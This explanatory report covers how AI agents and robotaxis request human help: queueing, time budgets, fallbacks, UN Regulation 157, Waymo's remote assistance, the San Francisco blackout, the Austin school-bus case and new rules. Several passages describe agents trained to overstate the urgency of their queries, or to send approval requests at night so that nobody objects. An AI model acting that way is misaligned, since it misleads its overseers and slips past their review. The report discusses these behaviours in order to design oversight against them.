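Most such methods learn from records of past decisions, which a company may not have for new overseers or new kinds of question. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns what each overseer is good at while it assigns the work, and stays within each one's long-run capacity. This requires sending overseers some questions to test their ability. If Ben never receives a contract query, the system can't discover that he has improved, but each one it sends him currently has a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The system should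 therefore run these tests only on questions where someone can correct a mistake.

### Agents that overstate their urgency

A priority rule requires information about how urgent each query is, and often only the agent that asks has it. If developers reward an agent for finishing its own task quickly, it gains from an early answer and loses nothing when other agents wait. Training can therefore teach it to overstate how urgent its queries are, even if nobody intended this.

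With the single overseer at 80% utilization, an ordinary query waits 9.5 minutes when a fifth of queries are urgent. One agent can cut that wait to about 1.9 minutes by marking its query as urgent. If every agent does this, all queries wait 8 minutes, which is about four times as long as the actually urgent ones should wait.

A company can give each agent an allowance of urgent queries, such as five a week, so that using one on a routine question leaves fewer for later. The allowance has to suit the agent's work, because an agent that manages live databases may have ten emergencies in a week, while one that drafts newsletters may have none.

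Prices are more flexible, because an agent can always get priority if it needs it enough. The company can charge an agent for the harm its priority does to others. In the earlier example, the c-mu rule puts the contract query last. Moving it ahead of the refund query makes the refund agent wait two more minutes and lose its $20 benefit, so the charge is $22. The contract agent should pay this, because it gains $502 by getting its answer before the deadline and a minute sooner than it would have given up. Without a deadline, it would save only two minutes, worth $4, and should stay last.

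The charge depends on the refund agent's costs, so the contract agent can't reduce it by misstating its own costs. But the charge affects an agent's behaviour only if it reduces the agent's reward or uses up a budget the agent needs. Wang and colleagues mention a bidding system by Costen and colleagues (2024) that weighs the direct benefit of help against what the system would learn about the operator's performance.

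Overseers can also check claims of urgency afterwards. The person who answers a query can often tell whether it was urgent, so recording this may take only a few seconds. If a false claim saves an agent 7.6 minutes at $2 a minute, the agent gains about $15. If overseers check one claim in ten, the penalty for a false one must exceed about $150 to make lying unprofitable.

Large penalties can also discourage honest claims. An agent may mistake a harmless command for a dangerous one, and if that costs it $150, it may learn to mark real emergencies as routine. It is safer to adjust the priority of future claims to the agent's record. If only 30% of the queries it marked urgent were urgent, the system can treat the next one as having a 30% chance of being urgent. Where possible, the system should judge urgency from records the agent can't edit, such as an order's delivery date or the type of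 command awaiting approval.

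## What an agent does when help comes late

Even a well-ordered queue can't guarantee that an answer arrives before the agent needs it. Every help-seeking agent therefore has a time budget, the time between when it asks for help and when it must act without an answer. It also needs a fallback, what it does if no answer arrives by then.

### Waiting or falling back at once

Suppose a purchasing agent has to order laptops and doesn't know whether the manager accepts refurbished ones. Her answer would save the company $400 on average. The fallback is to order new laptops from the usual supplier. That supplier's standard delivery closes in an hour, so if the agent waits the full hour and hears nothing, it pays $100 extra for express delivery. Asking and waiting cost another $10. The agent should wait if:

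chance of an answer in time × gain from the answer > chance of no answer in time × extra loss from falling back late + cost of asking and waiting

If the manager has a 70% chance of answering within the hour, the left side is $280 and the right side is $40, so the agent should wait. It should order at once only if the chance is below 22%.

The chance of getting an answer in time changes while the agent waits. Suppose the manager answers 65 of every 100 questions within ten minutes and only five more in the rest of the hour. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance that she will still answer in time is 5 in 35, or 14%. The agent was right to wait at first, but it should now place the order.

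A late fallback can be much worse than an early one. Imagine a driverless car that could pull onto the shoulder now, with a penalty of 10 for lost time, or ask for help that would let it drive on. If it waits until the shoulder ends and nobody answers, it has to brake hard in traffic, with a penalty of 1,000. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in time is above 99%. The designer can avoid this risk by ending the time budget while the early fallback is still possible. If the shoulder ends in 20 seconds and pulling over takes eight, the time budget is 12 seconds.

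### The parts of a response time

Response time includes sending the request and the answer over a network, waiting in a queue, and the time the overseer takes to understand the query and answer it. With ten overseers at 80% utilization, a query waits in the queue for 25 seconds on average, and the overseer then spends two minutes on it. If each message takes a quarter of a second to transmit, the network accounts for half a second out of about 145. A clearer description of the problem would save far more time than a faster connection.

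The best measurements of the human's share of the delay come from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. Each driver serves only one car, so there is no queue, and the request doesn't cross a network.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group and condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation measures differences between experimental conditions, so it doesn't show how much individual drivers differ.

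Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence about causes:

| What lengthened the take-over | Average increase |
|---|---|
| A visual request instead of a sound or vibration* | 1.41 seconds |
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds |
| Having had the eyes closed* | 1.19 seconds |
| Taking over for the first time, not the second | 1.00 second |
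| Being unable to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds |
| A visual task that left the hands free | 0.29 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect. Drivers probably respond more slowly with a longer time budget because they have time to check the mirrors or adjust their position before they take control. They still have a larger margin left. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds and 3.04 when they had seven, so the average margin grew from about 1.9 to 4.0 seconds.

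### Why the average is the wrong time budget

A time budget has to be long enough for slow responses as well as typical ones. Suppose drivers need 2.72 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of half that, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses. A budget of 2.72 seconds would then be too short for 41% of take-overs. One driver in 100 would need more than 7.3 seconds, and one in 1,000 would need more than 10.5.

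Real drivers may respond very slowly more often than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that the averages leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most studies tested the same people repeatedly, which makes them faster. For these reasons, the researchers say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget.

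In several of the experiments, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered too violently. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than designing new kinds of alert.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns a time budget and a fallback into law. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. When such a system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a request to take back control. If the driver doesn't respond, the following happens:

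1. **At the start**, the car shows a visual signal along with a sound or vibration. It also shuts off anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens, and it keeps driving.
2. **Within four seconds**, the warning becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a physical signal such as a vibration.
3. **After ten seconds at the earliest**, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

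A driver gets at least ten seconds before the manoeuvre begins, and the car then needs more time to stop. At a steady 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so it stops over half a kilometre after the first warning. If the need for a driver is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help.

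The ten-second wait does not apply in two kinds of emergency. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the minimum risk manoeuvre can start immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting.

The system also has to check that help is available before it needs any. It monitors signs such as blinking and head movement, and at least two of them must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. An agent that checks on its overseer in this way finds out that the overseer is unavailable before it reaches a decision it can't make alone.

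Regulators have continued to amend the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes an adopted amendment that changes terminology and where cars may change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend GRVA/2026/13* (2026) describes a British proposal that would, among other things, require manufacturers to report critical incidents. Neither summary lists a change to the ten seconds.

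### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless vehicle can't rely on a driver to take over, so when a trip can't or shouldn't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

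Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck's safety should not be affected if a remote assistant fails to respond for any reason (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The truck would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. If the trucks meet this design requirement, a late answer delays the truck but doesn't endanger anyone. The letter includes no test results showing how often they meet it.

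The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on replies from seven companies, objects that a vehicle may not be able to get off the road without the advice it is waiting for. It also reports how long a message takes to travel one way between a vehicle and a remote assistant:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
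| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 milliseconds | not given |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 milliseconds | not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | not given |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 milliseconds | not given |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 milliseconds | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver steers continuously from video, and at 50 km/h that delay puts the car about four metres ahead of where the video shows it. A vehicle that asks for remote advice keeps driving itself while it waits, and nobody has established what delay would be dangerous in that case.

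For advice, the total response time matters more. In its reply to Markey, Waymo put the average time between a request and the answer at "a matter of seconds", including transmission. If that means five seconds, two messages of 150 milliseconds each make up 6% of it, and a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 70 metres before the answer arrived. Moving every assistant to the US would save about a fifth of a second on each request that now goes abroad.

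Waymo says its cars resolve most of their questions before the assistant replies. When an answer arrives, the car checks it against the current situation and can reject it. Zoox describes a similar check for outdated advice. These are the companies' own claims, and Markey's office doubts that the checks always work.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback only if the agent can stop in a safe place. Regulation 157 requires a car to choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, but that may be its own lane if it can't change lanes. On a motorway, other drivers may not see the stopped car in time.

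Companies have prepared for such stops. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a lane on a high-speed road. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Tesla lets remote operators drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Both methods need a person and a working connection, so they may be unavailable when a car has stopped because it lost contact.

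Software agents can also cause problems by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it. After 6,000 records, it finds one it doesn't understand and stops to ask. Until somebody answers, the old database lacks 6,000 customers and the new one lacks 4,000, so an application that reads only one database will fail for some customers.

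The agent could instead run the whole move as a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels together, and safely cancel it if no answer arrives. But an open transaction may lock the records, which stops other programs from changing them while the agent waits. A better plan is to copy all the records first, ask about any problems, and delete the originals only after checking the copies. The agent can then pause for hours during the copying without leaving a customer unreachable.

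### Fallbacks for software agents

Software designers can often choose the time limit for a request, whereas a car's speed and surroundings largely determine how long it can wait. Designers should base the limit on how long overseers take to answer. If the average answer takes almost two and a half minutes, as with the ten overseers, a request that expires after 60 seconds will probably fail more often than it succeeds. A longer limit does little harm if the agent has a safe place to wait.

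The agent can also ask before it needs the answer. If overseers answer 95% of questions within 30 minutes, and the agent expects to need approval in 40 minutes, it should ask now. The rule for motorway exits in Regulation 157 follows the same principle. While it waits, the agent can do other work, such as comparing prices.

Some of the work an agent does while waiting for an answer may turn out to be wrong, so the agent should keep it reversible. It can edit a copy of the code, leave an email as a draft or put an order in the basket without paying. If the manager then says no, the company has lost only some computing time. Asking for permission would be pointless if the agent sent the email before the manager answered.

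Before a long wait, the agent should save a checkpoint, a record of what it has done, what it asked and what it planned to do next. If it asks at 1 a.m. and the manager answers at 9 a.m., it can resume from the checkpoint without repeating the work. It also has to check whether anything has changed since it asked. If the manager approved deleting 40 files and the folder now contains 43, the approval doesn't cover the other three. Approvals should therefore specify the exact action and expire after a set time. May Mobility similarly uses controls that prevent its vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

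If nobody answers a request in time, the agent should normally treat the silence as a refusal. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous, and overseers answer 70% of each kind in time. Treating silence as consent would let about 15 dangerous actions go ahead without review. Treating it as refusal would stop them, but about 285 harmless actions would also be delayed or abandoned. Refusal is the better rule if a dangerous action does more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, which is very likely when the action might delete a live database. Treating silence as consent could also teach an agent rewarded in training for completing tasks to send its requests at night, when nobody is there to object.

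Refusing to act is a poor fallback when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent discovers that an attacker is using a stolen password and asks whether to disable the account, waiting until morning for an answer leaves the attacker with access all night. Disabling the account may lock out a legitimate user, but someone can restore access the next day. For such cases, the designer should give the agent permission in advance to take that one step if nobody answers.

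## Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi is a help-seeking agent that may block a street while it waits for an answer. Companies that run driverless cars employ remote assistants, who respond to the cars' requests for help from an operations centre, and each assistant serves many cars. Waymo, which operates in six American cities, described its system in detail in a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey.

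### How Waymo handles a request

When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, the request goes through five steps:

1. The car sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently proceed, because the answer adds a safeguard.
2. Software matches the request with a free assistant who holds the certification for that type of request.
3. The assistant reviews the situation and sends back a piece of information or a suggested path.
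4. If the car still needs the answer, it checks it against its current surroundings, then accepts or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to a shared pool and waits for the next request, which can come from any car.

In one example from the letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road when the assistant suggested it.

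The simplest requests are to check whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean, and harder ones are to find a path around an obstacle. Assistants have to pass a test for each type of request, can use only the tools they are certified for, and recertify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before answering live requests. The most senior assistants form an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. This team works only in the United States, while about half of all assistants work in the Philippines.

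Certifying assistants for particular tasks splits the pool of available assistants, as other kinds of specialization do. If a hundred cars request paths at once, assistants certified only for cleanliness checks can't help. Waymo measures assistants on correctness and handling time, so it has to keep the pressure to be quick from leading to careless answers.

Companies also differ in how long they expect assistants to stay attentive. Waymo's assistants can log out whenever they are tired, and the software reassigns their tasks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, according to Interiano. None of the seven companies' letters gives the share of wrong answers, so outsiders can't tell which schedule works best.

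### Advice and remote driving

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance given from a distance without direct control of the vehicle. Its difference from remote driving affects staffing as well as delays, because a remote driver must attend to one car continuously, while an adviser can move on after a few seconds.

Most of the companies say their remote assistants only advise the cars. May Mobility's and Motional's cars can propose a plan for the assistant to approve. Approving a plan is probably quicker than drawing a path, but it carries a risk of approval fatigue. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and contrasts itself with other American and Chinese companies.

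Tesla's remote operators can give advice, change a car's path or destination, and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control and drive at up to 10 mph, but only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and its software grants access. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

### What seventy assistants can answer

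Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any time. They support about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock would take a total staff of almost 300 if each worked 40 hours a week.

The fleet drives over four million miles a week. If a moving car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 of the cars are moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant.

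The same figures put a limit on how often people can answer. Seventy assistants provide about 42 million seconds of working time a week:

70 assistants × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 miles ≈ 10.6 seconds per mile

If an average answer takes 30 seconds and assistants spend half their time answering, they can answer at most one request per 5.7 miles. Waymo publishes neither of those two numbers, and the limit depends heavily on them:

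| Time per answer | Limit at 50% utilization | Limit at 80% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | one per 1.9 miles | one per 1.2 miles |
| 30 seconds | one per 5.7 miles | one per 3.5 miles |
| 60 seconds | one per 11.3 miles | one per 7.1 miles |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates of how often the cars get help. The published figures are also consistent with people answering one 30-second request per 50 miles, which would keep them busy about 6% of the time. The real limits are somewhat lower than those in the table, because the fleet drives more than four million miles and the Event Response Team has other work. The cars can also send more requests than people answer, since the cars withdraw or resolve many of them.

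The fleet has grown since then. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 cars. Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep the February ratio. With 70, there would be one for every 64 cars. Having more cars per assistant is not necessarily less safe, because the cars may now need less help, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether they do.

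### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

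The county's transportation authority reports in its summary of a March public hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes (SFCTA, 2026). That would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two cars themselves.

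At least three cars directly obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. Emergency workers trying to clear the streets also had to wait, because the surge delayed answers on the hotline they use to reach Waymo. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

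Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

### Why the average ratio failed

The total number of questions was probably not the main problem. If about 70 assistants were on duty that day, as in February, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have answered one question about each of the 7,000 signals in 50 minutes, much less time than the blackout lasted. But many requests came at the same time, and some assistants would have been busy with other cities or lacked the right certification.

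Staffing based on averages works when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute. On average, ten cars ask each minute, and a minute with more than 20 requests occurs less than once in ten hours, so a team that can answer 20 requests a minute will almost always keep up. But if a power cut makes 150 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits more than seven minutes.

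Growth can hide this weakness. With 10,000 cars and an average of 100 requests a minute, a team that can answer 130 is about as safe from random peaks as the smaller team was with capacity for double its average. The company can therefore run with much less spare capacity relative to average demand. This works on ordinary days, but a power cut stops cars in proportion to the size of the fleet.

Delays can also create more requests. A car that waits in a junction blocks the cars behind it, and they may then ask for help too. Their situations are harder to resolve than the original question about a dark signal, so each answer takes longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates that delays could also spiral if a company has a poor system for sorting and assigning requests beyond its capacity. He has seen companies with such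 systems.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants helped them may have mattered. If one car is holding up four more, helping the first car may free all five, while helping the fifth achieves nothing until the others move. A queue that treats each car separately can't take this into account.

The classification of such systems is also disputed. Waymo classes its cars as level 4 on SAE's scale of automation, meaning they handle failures and stop safely without a person. According to Smith, a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver wouldn't.

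### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Preventing these requests is cheaper than hiring enough people for a rare peak, but it means that nobody checks the cars' decisions at those junctions, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars handle them well.

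A more general solution would increase the penalty for asking a question as the queue grows. On a quiet day, a confirmation takes a few seconds of an assistant's time. When 150 cars are waiting, it also delays every car behind it. A car that could confidently proceed should then stop asking, but one that can't see whether a junction is clear should still ask and wait.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologized and said it had set up a system to triage problems, adjusted its driving software, and given hotline staff more training. It declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of assistants to cars, or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, the city can't judge whether the fleet would cope with another blackout.

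Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. Taking cars off the road reduces new requests, but it works best before the cars are stuck.

Some later failures didn't involve questions, so faster answers wouldn't have fixed them. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic on 4 July 2026 and had to be towed. A fleet also needs enough people on the ground for days when many cars break down together.

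### A car that acted on a wrong answer

Even a prompt answer can make a car less safe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

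The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection played a part. The location at least rules out an overseas assistant. A month before the incident, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after reports of cars passing school buses, but the update did not prevent this incident.

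All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office says this case casts doubt on that assurance. Checking advice against the car's current surroundings is a good way to catch a suggested path that would hit something. But here the lane was presumably clear, and the car needed to know something about the bus. A car that asks because it doesn't trust its own reading of the lights has little basis for rejecting the answer.

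It could still weigh the answer against its own reading. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and assistants get 5% of such questions wrong. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active is:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

With children boarding, a 32% chance is far too high for the car to proceed, and waiting for the bus to leave would delay it only slightly. The car could also ask another assistant, and if that person independently said "No" as well, the probability would fall to about 2%. The extra question takes more human attention, but the car would ask it only when an answer contradicts what it has seen and a mistake could injure someone.

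### What the companies won't report

Markey's office asked how often the cars request help and how often the answer changes what they do. All seven companies refused to give their rates. Waymo said the figures were trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro said disclosing details of its operations could compromise security and privacy. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that comparisons between companies could mislead without standard definitions. The question does not appear in Tesla's published reply, in which the company said some answers would reveal trade secrets.

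Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers, and that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile. It argues that the raw number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well the cars drive.

Both claims may be true, but no one can check either without numbers. If requests per mile fell by half while mileage tripled, people would still receive 50% more requests. If the raw number is misleading, Waymo could publish how many requests people answer. Requests that a car resolves by itself can still take an assistant's time, because the assistant may already have started reading them.

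Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which it attributes to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. The share could also have fallen because other requests increased, so this doesn't show that Motional's cars need less help overall.

May Mobility's objection has some force, since one company might count a cleanliness check as a request and another might not. A regulator could solve this by defining the terms. A useful report would then contain:

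| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, by type and city | Separates routine checks from help with driving |
| Share that people answered, and share that changed the car's plan | Measures how much the cars depend on people |
| Slowest 1% of response times, and times in the busiest hour | Reveals delays that an average hides |
| Assistants on duty and their utilization, by certification | Indicates how large a surge the company can absorb |
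| Requests with no answer in time, and minutes spent blocking traffic | Tests the fallback |
| Wrong answers found in random audits, and how many the cars rejected | Tests both the assistants and the cars' checks |
| Uses of direct control | Separates advice from remote driving |

Much of this information should be easy to produce, because Waymo already logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day. Waymo objects to releasing such data without legal protection, but a regulator could collect the details in confidence and publish totals.

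Existing checks don't fill the gap. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed the industry's guideline, but an audit of procedures doesn't measure how often cars ask for help or how long they wait. Companies also have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which sought in a 2026 notice to renew its incident reporting for three years in a streamlined form. But the school-bus case involved no crash, and the Austin school district reported the cars passing its buses.

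### New rules

As of April 2026, Markey had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation to regulate it, according to Blasting News' *Veicoli autonomi, Markey denuncia 'grave mancanza di trasparenza'* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says the law sets rules for where remote drivers work and how they are licensed. It also requires companies to provide technicians who can attend incidents in person, and to notify local governments when a failure affects the whole system.

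Engadget reports that companies will have to report how quickly they respond to incidents and will face penalties if their cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout would presumably have led to a penalty. Such penalties give companies a reason to plan for peak demand as well as average demand.

The version that passed the state Senate also covered remote assistants, set staffing standards and required the state to publish statistics on interventions, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese’s SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. Later amendments appear to have met some of the industry's concerns, so the final law may be weaker on these points. A law that covered only remote drivers wouldn't affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who give advice but don't drive.

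At the federal level, NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about driverless cars that obstruct emergency workers. It said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that it expected developers to fix the problem. Later that month it opened a public docket for comments on its first new guidance for automated driving since 2017. The topics include remote assistance (Mondaq, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters as they are ready and accept comments for a year. Unlike regulation, guidance doesn't bind companies, but it could supply the standard definitions that May Mobility says are missing.

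A bill in Congress introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require an emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard. To meet that standard during a blackout, a company would need staff in reserve or a way to keep the hotline separate from the cars' requests. The bill would also let authorities order robotaxis to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply. A second bill in Congress, which covers driverless trucks, would require remote staff who perform the driving task to hold commercial licences and work in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

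SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants. Better training might have prevented the wrong answer in Austin but would have done little for the cars waiting in San Francisco.
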